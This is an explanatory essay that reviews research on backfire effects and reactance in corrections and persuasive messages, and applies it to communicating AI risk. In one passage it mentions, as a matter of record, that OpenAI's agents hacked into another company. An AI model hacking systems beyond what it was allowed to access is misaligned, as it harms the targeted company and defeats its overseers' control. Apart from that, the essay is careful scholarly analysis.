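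This is a backfire on policy support, which isn't quite the same as disbelieving the warning. The estimate for Republicans comes from a straight line fitted to the whole sample. It applies to someone at about 4.5 on a scale from 0 (strong Democrat) to 6 (strong Republican), whereas the average participant was at 2.6. Each condition had about 80 people, probably only a minority of them Republicans, so the evidence for the backfire is weak.

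### From a threat to a stronger belief

Drawing on earlier work by the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people argue themselves into a more extreme position when information contradicts, and so threatens, a belief tied to their politics or identity. If they are right, centrists and opponents should respond normally, because they have no such belief to defend.

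The threatened person then looks for objections. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), Lord and colleagues suggested that people tend to accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't. Scrutiny takes effort and produces counterarguments, some recalled from memory and some thought up on the spot.

Finally, people still remember these counterarguments after the message ends. For example, a sceptic might at first dismiss AI risk only because chatbots make silly mistakes. The sceptic then reads an article arguing that future systems could escape human control. While looking for flaws in it, the sceptic recalls that earlier predictions of doom failed, that the company quoted in the article sells AI, and that engineers can switch a computer off. When a pollster calls an hour later, the sceptic has four reasons instead of one and gives a more dismissive answer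 than before.

Counterarguing causes backfire only when the objections outweigh the article. If they just cancel it out, the article has no effect, and if they answer only part of its case, the sceptic becomes slightly more worried. Nyhan and Reifler don't expect backfire every time. They say that people should eventually give in to unwelcome information if there is enough of it or it is clear enough.

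Some evidence supports parts of this account. Hart and Nisbet cite a mock election in which the political scientist David Redlawsk found that people spent longer on negative information about a candidate they liked, and ended up liking the candidate more. But Nyhan and Reifler didn't record their students' objections. They inferred from the shift in beliefs that the students had argued against the corrections, and called for research on what people think and feel when they see a correction.

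People often confuse this mechanism with another, in which repeating a myth makes it familiar and familiar statements feel true. A correction that begins "Vaccines do not cause autism" could then leave some readers remembering only that vaccines and autism are linked. This could happen to anyone, even people who had no prior opinion and did not feel threatened, and the remedy would be to avoid repeating the myth. Familiarity explains the 2010 results poorly, because the students in the control groups also read the politician's claim, and the correction strengthened belief in it only among conservatives.

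The two mechanisms lead to nearly opposite predictions about AI warnings. If familiarity drives belief, hearing often about the risk of extinction should make it more believable, even to doubters. An advocate who keeps mentioning that some people call the risk hype would be making that claim more believable too.

### How a few small subgroups became advice for everyone

*When Corrections Fail* became famous. Wood and Porter (2018) found more than 300 news articles that mentioned both the effect and Nyhan or Reifler, and calculated that scholars had cited the paper four times as often as any other published in the same journal over the previous decade. Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, lists 13 policy sources that refer to the paper.

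The paper is fairly careful. Nyhan and Reifler report backfire in "several cases", discuss the test that reversed, and ask for replications with people who aren't students. Others tended to leave out such qualifications when they passed the findings on. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, reported that "the pro-vaccine messages" had reduced belief in the autism link and lowered the intention to vaccinate, especially among the least favourable parents. But only one of the four messages had either effect, and the researchers found the drop in intention only among those parents.

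The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concluded from the vaccine studies that current efforts to persuade people to vaccinate "may no longer be working". It advised keeping explanations short, replacing a myth with an alternative explanation, and stopping myths from growing "through mere familiarity", although the vaccine researchers had explained their results by something other than familiarity.

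The researchers and people close to them also gave practical advice. Nyhan and Reifler's guide for journalists, *Misinformation and Fact checking*, recommends not repeating false claims. Erik Nisbet's brother advised climate campaigners, in a piece for Big Think, to highlight risks to people in the same state or city as their audience. The only evidence he cited was the experiment with 240 shoppers.

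Some of this advice is sensible anyway, and a campaigner loses little by keeping an explanation short. The belief that giving people facts strengthens their mistaken views is more harmful, because someone who accepts it may decide to say nothing to the people who most need to hear the facts.

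## What did larger tests of the backfire effect find?

In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues and found none that triggered a backfire (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2019). They had set out to learn which issues made liberals backfire and which made conservatives do so. Wood told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they "went to incredible lengths to find backfire", correcting the most controversial politicians they could find at the height of a presidential primary.

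### Fifty-two corrections

The experiments mostly followed Nyhan and Reifler's design, in which only some participants see a correction of a politician's claim. Wood and Porter classed speakers as liberal or conservative to see how participants responded when a correction contradicted someone on their own side. In one mock article, Senator Bernie Sanders claimed that the Environmental Protection Agency had found that fracking polluted water supplies. In another, Donald Trump claimed that his tax cuts would increase federal revenue. If people defend beliefs tied to their politics, liberals should have resisted the first correction and conservatives the second.

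People accepted a correction more readily when it embarrassed the other side, but they generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts when it embarrassed their own. Flynn and Li note in a summary of the paper that there was no backfire even when both the claim and the speaker matched the participant's politics.

According to Poynter, a 2016 draft of the paper covered 36 issues and 8,100 participants, and only the correction of the 2005 claim about Iraqi weapons backfired. It backfired when the researchers asked a convoluted question about the weapons but not when they asked a simpler one, which is presumably why the final paper counts no backfires.

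Porter suggested that the Iraq war may have been unusually likely to provoke backfire because it stirred intense feelings for years, but that wouldn't explain why the wording mattered. If the correction had made conservatives more certain that Iraq had the weapons, a simple question should have detected this at least as well as a complicated one. Nyhan and Reifler's result had also reversed when they simplified the question, so the wording now looks like the best explanation for both results.

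Some of the corrections were easy to accept because they didn't quite contradict the claim. Hillary Clinton had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence", and the correction was that gun violence had fallen by about half in 20 years, but a loyal Democrat could believe both. The researchers therefore had people rate how closely each correction matched its claim, from 0 to 100, and the scores varied widely. A promise that President Obama would champion undocumented immigrants, paired with evidence that he had deported many of them, scored 81.7. Mitt Romney's remark about America using a credit card from the Bank of China, paired with the fact that China held about 15% of American debt, scored 47.2. Wood said that he and Porter also tested corrections of literally false claims, and that people responded to those just as well.

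A more important limit is that the corrections changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. Someone who learns that gun violence has fallen can still want stricter gun laws, and may have good reasons to.

### Arguments about policy

Guess and Coppock tested opinions more directly. In each of their three experiments, they asked participants for their views, then invited them back and randomly assigned what they would see. They could therefore measure the message's effect separately for people who already disagreed with it.

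The first experiment took place in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented study suggesting that gun control reduced deaths, graphs suggesting the opposite, or no graphs. In the second experiment, people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Of the four persuasive videos, two argued for an increase, one by a popular video blogger and the other by a former US Secretary of Labor, and two argued against it. A small placebo group watched dull videos about state wage rules.

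Guess and Coppock's third experiment repeated Lord and colleagues' death penalty study, adding the random assignment that the original lacked. It had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in the paper's *Errata*. Each participant read two reports: both supported deterrence, both contradicted it, the two disagreed, or one or both had no clear result.

| Participants | What they saw | What the researchers measured | Effect |
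|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of gun control | Evidence for gun control | Support for stricter laws | +2 percentage points (not significant) |
| Supporters of gun control | Evidence against gun control | Support for stricter laws | −7 percentage points |
| Opponents of a higher minimum wage | Two videos for an increase | Support for an increase, 1 to 7 | +0.77 |
| Supporters of a higher minimum wage | Two videos against an increase | Support for an increase, 1 to 7 | −0.48 |
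| Opponents of the death penalty | Each extra report that it deters crime | Belief that it deters, 1 to 7 | +0.31 |
| Supporters of the death penalty | Each extra report that it increases crime | Belief that it deters, 1 to 7 | −0.36 |

Every group in the table moved in the direction of the evidence. Across all outcomes, 23 of 24 estimates were in the expected direction, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. In the two experiments with a follow-up survey, the effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later, with no sign of a delayed backlash.

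The minimum wage effects are relative to people who watched one video on each side. A comparison with the placebo group is closer to the strict definition of backfire. By the paper's estimates, opponents who watched two videos supporting an increase scored about 0.43 points higher than opponents in the placebo group, and the minimum wage they preferred was about $1.20 higher. These figures are rough, because only 93 people in the whole experiment watched the placebo videos, but they are in the same direction as the effects in the first comparison. The death penalty experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show what would have happened without any reading.

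A modest backfire is also possible in the gun control result, whose margin of error runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points among opponents to a rise of about 10. Floor effects could hide a backfire too, because people already at the lowest answer cannot go lower. Death penalty opponents averaged below 2 on the seven-point question about their support for it, so a message that hardened their views would hardly have shown up there. The question about the preferred minimum wage left more room for answers to fall, since opponents averaged about $7 and could have answered anything down to zero, yet the videos for an increase raised their answers.

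Reading two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents. Many opponents seem to have accepted that executions might deter murder but still opposed them, much as Wood and Porter's participants accepted the facts but kept their policy views.

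A minority could still have backfired without showing up in these averages. Guess and Coppock looked for such a minority with a machine-learning method that estimates an effect for each person from traits such as party, ideology and how extreme their opinions were. Most people's estimated effects were in the expected direction, and those that weren't were never clearly different from zero. The spread of answers gives one small hint of backfire. Among people who watched one pair of opposing wage videos, the standard deviation of support was 2.09, compared with 1.64 in the placebo group. Some of them may have backfired, or some may have found one video much more convincing than other viewers did.

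### How noise can imitate backfire

In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspect that unreliable survey questions produced some of the many earlier reports of backfire. A question is unreliable if people answer it differently on different days without having changed their minds. Single questions tend to be less reliable than scales that average several, and 81% of the backfires in the review came from single questions. Researchers found a backfire in 37% of the tests that used one question, compared with 8% of those that used several.

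For example, suppose everyone's settled belief in a false claim is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but people answer carelessly. Each time a researcher asks, a random third of them say 3, another third say 5 and the rest say 7. A correction then lowers everyone's settled belief by one point, so the answers become 2, 4 or 6.

| First answer | Average second answer, no correction | Average second answer, after correction |
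|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 |

The correction worked on everyone who first said 3. They rose to an average of 4 after reading it, but would have risen to 5 without it. A researcher without a control group would see only the rise to 4 and conclude that the correction backfired among those who believed the claim least. Counting the individuals who moved the wrong way can also mislead. One in nine of the corrected people go up by at least two points (from 3 to 6), but so do one in three of those who read no correction.

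People's belief in a false claim can rise even when they haven't read a correction. In their 2022 test of 21 false claims, Swire-Thompson and colleagues counted how many people raised their belief in each claim by at least two points over three weeks. In the first experiment, with 388 participants, an average of 24% of the control group did so, compared with 13% of those who had read corrections. The researchers didn't assign people to groups randomly in that experiment, but they did in the second, which had 532 participants, and increases of this size were again more common in the control group. For every claim, they were at least as common in the control group as among people who had read corrections.

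Claims that people rated inconsistently had the most apparent backfires. The correlation between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. The claims that mattered most to people or that they believed most strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the usual theory predicts they would be.

That correlation is partly automatic, because a noisier question will always produce more people whose answers rise by two points. It shows that individual rises are a poor measure of backfire, but not that noise caused every backfire in the literature. Regression to the mean also can't explain the 2010 experiments, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups.

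A better explanation for those is ordinary chance in small groups, helped by the number of places one could look. By the usual statistical standard, a correction that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to backfire in any one group. With ten separate groups to check, the chance that at least one will show a backfire is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

The 2020 review found backfires in groups with little in common, including parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. If a single psychological mechanism caused these backfires, we would expect to see them more often in the same kinds of people. Attempts to repeat the studies have also given the effect little support. Haglin repeated the flu vaccine experiment with the same methods and materials and found no backfire.

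Chance alone should exaggerate a correction's success as often as it produces an apparent backfire, but a correction that seems to make people believe a falsehood is more newsworthy. Guess and Coppock suggest that the idea of backfire may also have spread because an experiment can prove that it happens but can never rule it out.

Better measurement is a fairly easy remedy. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier experiment on vaccine myths that had found a backfire, but asked several questions about each outcome and took measurements before the messages, immediately after and a week later. It found no backfire from repeating the myths or from frightening people.

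For AI warnings, regression to the mean would produce false backfires mainly among the worried, whose very high first answers tend to fall when they are asked again. The 2020 review describes the same pattern in a vaccine experiment by Horne and colleagues with 315 adults. Those least favourable to vaccines were the most open to persuasion, while the message appeared to backfire among those most favourable. The researchers attributed this to regression to the mean.

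### A month of opposing tweets

Probably the best evidence that backfire sometimes happens comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group money to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. At the end, Republicans who had followed the liberal account held substantially more conservative views than Republicans in the control group. Democrats who had followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

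The experiment had random assignment and a control group, took place on people's own Twitter feeds, and measured opinions on a range of social policies. Unreliable questions therefore can't easily explain the result, which meets the strict definition of a backfire, at least for Republicans.

It is less clear that Republicans are more prone to backfire than Democrats. Only one group's change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two groups' changes differed. The size of the effect is also hard to estimate, because the researchers could pay people to follow an account but couldn't make them read it. An estimate for everyone offered payment includes people who ignored the posts, and estimating the effect on attentive readers requires assumptions about how they differ from the rest.

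The bigger difficulty is that it's unclear what the Republicans were reacting to. Over a month, the liberal account would have passed on arguments, slogans, jokes and insults, mostly from people trying to rally their own side rather than win over the other. Nobody can say which of these caused the reaction, or whether any single post would have had an effect. People can also oppose a policy because a politician they dislike supports it, whether or not they find the arguments convincing. Guess and Coppock deliberately distinguished this kind of partisan cue from the effect of information. They also speculated that evidence might push people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other, which fits the Twitter result well.

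Somebody who watches one AI safety video is in much the same position as the people who watched the minimum wage videos, but the Republicans in the Twitter experiment are a closer match for somebody whose feed is full every day of predictions of doom from people they can't stand.

### What Nyhan now thinks

Nyhan himself no longer thinks backfire explains much about why false beliefs persist. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he argues that later researchers and journalists overgeneralized the original finding and exaggerated its importance. Corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. False beliefs survive because the effect of a correction fades and because politicians and the media keep repeating claims that people would like to believe.

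Campaigners would do better to keep quiet if corrections backfired, but if corrections work and then wear off, campaigners should repeat them and also try to persuade the people their audience takes cues from. Even then, a more accurate belief may not change a person's attitude.

Some newer studies still report backfires, though mostly small ones in unexpected places. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that teach viewers to recognise manipulative techniques. Some viewers became worse at judging content that wasn't manipulative, and some became more willing to share certain manipulative posts. The researchers suggest that the videos may have included too much theory and made people see manipulation everywhere.

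*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* is more relevant to AI because it tested a persuasive message rather than a fact-check. It found some evidence that the message reduced intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways, but this was among left-wing participants, who one would expect to be the easiest to persuade. The researchers mention unreliable measures as a possible explanation. If the effect is real, it isn't the one Nyhan and Reifler proposed, since these participants had no opposing belief to defend.

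### From fact-checks to forecasts

Most of these studies corrected facts that people could look up. The American government publishes its tax revenue, for example, so a participant who trusts the figures knows the right answer. But no record can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the coming decades. Experts disagree about it, and a sceptic can reject a warning without denying any established fact. A warning should therefore persuade fewer people than a fact-check does, and a null effect among dismissive respondents wouldn't be surprising.

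It doesn't follow that a warning is more likely to backfire, though one argument that it might is that a forecast gives people more to object to. Wood and Porter point out that a weak correction might reveal how weak the case is, while a strong one might provoke more forceful counterarguing. Both risks seem greater when the message is a chain of guesses about future technology, because a sceptic who finds one step implausible can reject the rest.

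The minimum wage experiment is the best argument on the other side. What the minimum wage ought to be isn't a checkable fact, yet opponents who watched the videos moved towards the position presented in them. Guess and Coppock also cite research on gay rights, in which experiments and surveys over time found no backlash among the public as a whole or in the groups most likely to react badly. So the absence of backfire isn't limited to checkable facts. But people have argued about wages for a long time and most know roughly what they think, while many have barely thought about AI causing human extinction.

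That unfamiliarity makes the measurement problem worse. In the 2022 test, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that people answered much less consistently about claims that were new to them. If the same holds for AI, many people in surveys will give a lower estimate of the danger after a warning just because their answers vary by chance. Anyone looking for a backfire will be able to find an apparent one, especially in a small group of sceptics who answered a single question.

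Many AI warnings contain both facts and forecasts. It is a matter of record that OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, but any conclusion about extinction drawn from this is a forecast. The research on corrections suggests that most sceptics who hear about the hacking will accept that it happened. The death penalty experiment suggests that they may then change their minds very little about the risk of extinction.

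The large tests give good reason to expect that a single, calmly argued warning will leave dismissive people about as concerned as before, or slightly more so. They give less reason for optimism about years of warnings from people the audience distrusts, particularly if AI risk becomes a partisan issue. They are also a poor guide to messages that demand more of readers than a fact-check does. Readers of a fact-check are asked only to change a belief, whereas readers of many AI warnings are also told what to fear, whom to blame and which law to support.

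## What is reactance, and what provokes it?

Many people dislike being told what to think or do, even by someone they agree with. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm built a theory around this reaction, which he called reactance. He thought that people react this way to defend their freedom to choose, so a pushy message could put off even someone with no firm opinion on the subject. Nyhan and Reifler proposed a different cause of backfire, which is that people defend a belief against information that contradicts it.

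### Brehm's four steps

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the research since 1966, divides reactance theory into four steps. The first is a freedom that a person believes they have, either to act or to hold an opinion. It can be something they have done before, can do now or could do later, but they have to know about it and feel able to exercise it.

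Next, something threatens the freedom. A ban removes it outright, while an attempt at persuasion only pressures the listener, who can still say no. The threat then produces reactance, an unpleasant urge to get the freedom back. Brehm used the word for the urge itself, but researchers now mostly use it for the anger and counterarguing by which they measure that urge.

In the last step, the person tries to restore the freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage American college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. A student who couldn't get a drink might instead watch friends drink or encourage them to. People can relieve the feeling by being hostile to whoever threatened them or belittling that person. The forbidden option also often becomes more attractive.

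Someone who reads an overbearing article about AI might therefore lower their estimate of the risk, which would be a backfire. But they might relieve their reactance just as well by deciding that the writer is a crank, without changing their estimate. The theory predicts resistance much more firmly than it predicts what form it will take.

More severe threats to freedom provoke stronger reactance, and people tend to resist more when they can tell that someone is trying to persuade them. They can also react to threats to someone else's freedom, though their bodies respond more slowly than to threats to their own. Brehm expected more reactance when a message threatens a larger share of a person's freedoms, but few researchers have tested this, and their results conflict.

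Confidence seems to matter too. In a 2021 study, Rosenberg and Siegel found that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it provoked no more reactance than a supportive message did. If that holds for AI, people who are sure the danger is hype should react worse to a controlling message than people who merely doubt the danger.

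### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from its effects. They took it as evidence of reactance when people did the opposite of what a message asked. This made the theory hard to test, because people can reject a message for many other reasons.

In 2005, Dillard and Shen compared four models of what reactance consists of and found that a blend of anger and negative thoughts, which they called the intertwined model, fit best. In this model, people who feel that a message threatens their freedom become angry and silently argue against it at the same time, and they end up agreeing with it less. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, a 2013 meta-analysis by Rains also supported the blend. Rains recommended treating the perceived threat as a separate step before the anger and negative thoughts.

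Questionnaires now measure each part. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used statements like these.

| What the researchers measured | Example statements |
|---|---|
| Freedom threat | "The message tried to make a decision for me"; "The message tried to manipulate me" |
| Anger | "This message makes me feel irritated" |
| Negative thoughts | "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable" |

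Dillard and Shen measured negative thoughts by asking people to list what went through their minds. Those lists take a lot of work to code, and *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*, a protocol for another large trial, uses rating scales instead because of its sample size.

Some of these statements measure more than reactance. A sceptic who thinks extinction talk is a sales technique will agree that an AI company's warning tried to manipulate them, without feeling any less free to ignore it. Someone who calmly finds an argument weak will also report unfavourable thoughts. Ordinary disagreement can therefore look like reactance in the scores, which are almost certain to be higher among people the message failed to persuade. Anger is probably a better sign of reactance, since people can disagree with a message without being annoyed by it.

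Psychologists also describe some people as high in trait reactance, meaning they are generally quick to see a threat to their freedom. The best-known questionnaire for measuring this trait, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, has 14 statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory provoked more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people with high trait scores.

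Not everyone accepts that reactance is a stable trait. Critics say the scales used to measure it explain little of people's behavior and may only measure a tendency to feel bad. Scores on the Hong scale have also been inconsistent in predicting reactions to provocative messages. These doubts are a reason not to assume that people who dismiss AI risk are simply contrary by nature, especially as many give specific reasons for their view.

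### The missing group

Researchers usually test the theory by giving two groups the same advice in different wording. One group's message uses forceful words such as "must" and "should", and the other's uses mild words such as "perhaps" and "possibly".

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. As Petrova (2026) explains in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, forceful wording made people feel that a message restricted their choices. People who felt this were angrier and had more negative thoughts, and people who reacted this way were harder to persuade. The link between these reactions and persuasion was fairly weak, and results varied widely between studies. Messages with more forceful features, such as exclamation marks and commands, didn't reliably provoke stronger reactions, so an editor can't assume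 that cutting one "must" will make much difference.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.21 between forceful wording and anger. Persuasion had a correlation of −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. Stressing the benefits of acting rather than the drawbacks of not acting made no detectable difference.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what forceful wording costs. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.21 means that readers of the forceful message are about 0.43 SD angrier than readers of the mild one. If each SD of anger reduces persuasion by 0.23 SD, the loss is

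0.43 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10 SD

The true loss may well be smaller, because some people may have become angry at a message only after it had failed to convince them. But 0.1 SD is about the size that Coppock considers usual for the whole effect of an op-ed, so a forceful op-ed could lose most of its persuasive effect to anger.

Many of these experiments lack a control group that saw no message, so they can't show whether a forceful message does worse than no message at all. Descriptions of the experiments often obscure this. Petrova writes that telling people what they must do "can backfire", and Rosenberg and colleagues say a 1991 experiment demonstrated a boomerang effect because forceful messages increased students' drinking more than mild ones did. That comparison alone doesn't show that either group drank more than students who saw no message.

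*When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with 240 and 259 participants, on pictures in environmental appeals. Some kinds of image made people feel more threatened and persuaded them less than other kinds did, but despite the title, that isn't backfire in the strict sense. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every message, whatever its picture.

### Does stating the climate consensus provoke doubters?

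Climate campaigners often tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. This message is probably the closest well-studied parallel to a warning about AI, because it reports what experts believe about a large danger that part of the audience already dismisses. It doesn't tell anyone what to do, so if it provokes reactance, the threatened freedom must be something like the freedom to judge the evidence for oneself.

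*Psychological Reactance From Reading Basic Facts on Climate Change* (Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski, 2019) found that the consensus message provoked reactance only among people who questioned whether climate change exists. When the analysis also included party, reactance increased among Republicans who had these doubts. People who felt more reactance were less supportive of climate policy, believed less in climate change and saw less risk in it. The researchers concluded that reactance may lead to backfire.

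Their evidence for this was an indirect effect, which multiplies the message's effect on reactance by the link between reactance and opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises doubters' reactance by 0.3 points and that each point of reactance goes with 0.4 points less support for a policy. The indirect effect is

0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12

If the message also persuades the same doubters by 0.20 points in other ways, they end up 0.08 points more supportive than if they had read nothing, so the message hasn't backfired even though its indirect effect is negative. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) point out in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* that the total effect on policy support in this study is unknown. The link between reactance and opinion is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the message but not the anger.

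Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and Edward Maibach, who favour consensus messages, tried to repeat the result with 6,301 American adults. They found no sign of reactance among Republicans, conservatives or people who were already dismissive. Doubters were more likely to call the message manipulative, but this was true in every experimental group, so reading the message can't have caused it.

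The two teams had used different procedures and measures. Chinn and Hart then ran an experiment that included both, and found that people who saw the consensus message reported more reactance than those who saw no message. Republicans accounted for most of the difference. Chinn and Hart warned that well-meaning campaigners may "inadvertently calcify positions against climate action". They collected their data while many states had COVID-19 stay-at-home orders, when Americans may have been unusually sensitive about their freedom. However, worry about the virus was about the same in each group.

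Van der Linden, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Do Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance?*, replied that the difference between the parties was too small to be strong evidence. They also argued that reactance matters only if it changes what people end up thinking about the climate. That seems right for an advocate who wants to change opinions, though an angry audience may be less willing to listen next time.

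Chinn and Hart (2021), in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, examined whether asking sceptics about their views before showing them a message about the scientific consensus on climate change alters the results, and described the findings as inconsistent. Van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Consensus Messages and the Importance of a Pre-Test*, read the same data as clear evidence of positive indirect effects on beliefs and on support for public action, and said that these were larger among conservatives. A consensus message could easily annoy a doubter while also teaching them that more scientists agree than they had thought, and only a comparison with people who saw no message shows which indirect effect matters more.

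Rode and colleagues pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 American participants. Every experiment had a control group that saw no climate message. On average, consensus messages raised concern, belief and policy support by 0.09 standard deviations.

| Group | Effect of consensus messages (SD) | Effect of other climate messages (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Moderates | +0.08 | +0.09 |
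| Liberals | +0.11 | +0.08 |

The difference between conservatives and liberals was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range for conservatives runs from just below zero to 0.13, so the message may have had no effect on them, but a sizeable average backfire is very unlikely. A single new study could still find a small backfire, because Rode and colleagues estimate that the true effect among conservatives in such a study would probably lie between −0.06 and 0.19. They conclude that conservatives may well feel some reactance, as people usually do when they hear the other side's case, but that there is little evidence of backfire.

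However, their analysis sorted people by politics, whereas Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski had found reactance among people who doubted climate change. Many conservatives accept that the climate is changing, and their answers could hide a backfire among those who don't. Zhou (2016) reports a backfire among Republicans and people who lean Republican. After reading persuasive messages about climate change, they opposed government action more, were less willing to act themselves and became surer of their views. Zhou's messages argued for climate action, contrary to the party line. Such arguments are harder for a Republican to accept than a statement about what scientists think. One study doesn't outweigh the 20 that Rode and colleagues pooled, but it is a reason not to treat their average as a guarantee against backfire.

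*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found, somewhat reassuringly, that the message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement no better when they trusted climate scientists than when they didn't. This may be partly because trusting people's estimates were already more accurate, which left less to correct. *Why the effectiveness of simple messages about the scientific consensus*, a preprint, objects that participants may just be repeating the figure they have read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, another preprint, defends the messages against that objection. The objection is weaker for results on policy support, because reading that 97% of scientists agree doesn't give participants an answer to repeat when they are asked about a carbon tax.

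People who warn about AI risk have no equivalent of the 97% consensus figure for climate change, so a sceptic who resents being told what experts think can correctly reply that the experts disagree. A researcher might count that reply as reactance, but it is valid whether or not the sceptic is resentful.

### Facts with and without pressure

Researchers at LMU Munich tested how people respond when a message adds moral pressure to its facts. They showed Instagram users posts about climate change in two experiments, one with more than 500 participants and the other with more than 1,100. LMU Munich's *Typography and Cartography of Reactance* describes the posts as fictional and about the carbon emissions of either air travel or smartphones. Some posts gave only the facts, while others added strong language and pressure to take personal responsibility. Participants could write a comment and then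 filled in a questionnaire about their reactance.

The posts with pressure provoked more reactance. In their comments, people who saw these posts more often complained about limits on their freedom, while people who saw only facts more often discussed the quality of the science, cited references or proposed other things to do.

The researchers say that even the posts that gave only facts raised reactance, and that participants often expressed their frustration by criticizing the sources or saying that somebody else should act. They sorted the comments into eight types. In one, the commenter asks, "Why should I change when big corporations are the real problem?" In another, the commenter simply writes, "This is the stupidest idea ever. Get lost!" Someone who answers an AI warning by asking about deepfakes or job losses may be deflecting in the same way, or may sincerely think those problems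 are worse, and we can't tell which from the comments alone.

This work is still preliminary. The team's summary reports no effect sizes and doesn't mention a control group that saw no post, so it supports the claim that pressure adds to reactance but doesn't show that either kind of post backfired. Participants also wrote their comments before answering the questionnaire, and writing an angry comment may have made some of them angrier.

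LMU Munich's *The Psychological Reactance Process Model* could explain why some people get angry at a warning while others tune it out. It extends Dillard and Shen's account with a stage in which people judge how much a message restricts them, who is responsible and whether they can do anything about it. People who feel in control tend to become angry and may argue back, while people who feel powerless may become anxious and avoid the subject. An AI developer might reject a warning by writing a rebuttal, while a worried parent might reject it by scrolling past.

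### Which freedoms could an AI warning threaten?

The most obvious freedom that people may feel is threatened is the freedom to use AI. Millions of people rely on chatbots for work or study, and a call to stop or slow AI may sound to them like a plan to take those tools away. Reactance depends on what people think is under threat, so a campaign to pause the training of more powerful models may provoke them if it doesn't explain that existing chatbots would keep running.

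Far fewer people build AI. A pause threatens the career of an engineer or start-up founder, as well as a hobby or a belief, so reactance theory predicts a strong reaction. Other people may react on their behalf. But most Americans don't seem to see rapid AI progress as their own freedom, since the large majority in the Quinnipiac University Poll would accept slower development for the sake of safety standards.

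People are free to judge the evidence for themselves, and a warning threatens that freedom by implying that the question is closed or that only a fool or a shill could disagree. This is the freedom most relevant to people who dismiss the risk, because they have already reached a judgement and accepting the warning would mean giving it up.

People can also dismiss a warning without feeling that it threatens their freedom. Someone who thinks AI is too unreliable to be dangerous may find the warning silly and feel no pressure. Someone who thinks the warning is marketing may be angry about dishonesty rather than about their freedom. Softer wording might not help with either.

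### Two messages compared

The table shows how dismissive people might respond to a warning that says "extinction is possible" and to one that says "you must support a pause". These responses are predictions from reactance theory, not findings.

| Outcome | "Extinction is possible" | "You must support a pause" |
|---|---|---|
| Freedoms under threat | Judging the evidence, slightly | Judging the evidence, choosing a policy and perhaps using or building AI |
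| Anger | Little | More, especially among people who use or build AI |
| Estimate of the risk, compared with no message | No change or a small rise | A smaller rise, no change or a fall |
| Support for a pause, compared with no message | Little change | The likeliest place for a backfire |
| Opinion of the speaker | Little change | Worse |

A sceptic can agree that extinction is possible and still put the chance at one in a million. Saying only that it is possible therefore gives them hardly anything to resist, but for the same reason it may not change their mind much.

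The demand for a pause uses the word "must", leaves no alternative and makes the speaker's intention obvious, so it should provoke more anger. The most direct way for someone to restore their freedom is to oppose the pause, which they could do without changing their view of the danger. But "there is no danger" is a convenient reason to oppose a pause, so their estimate of the risk might fall too. The theory doesn't predict how often that would happen. The climate experiments suggest that it usually wouldn't after a single message, although stating a consensus is much gentler than demanding a pause.

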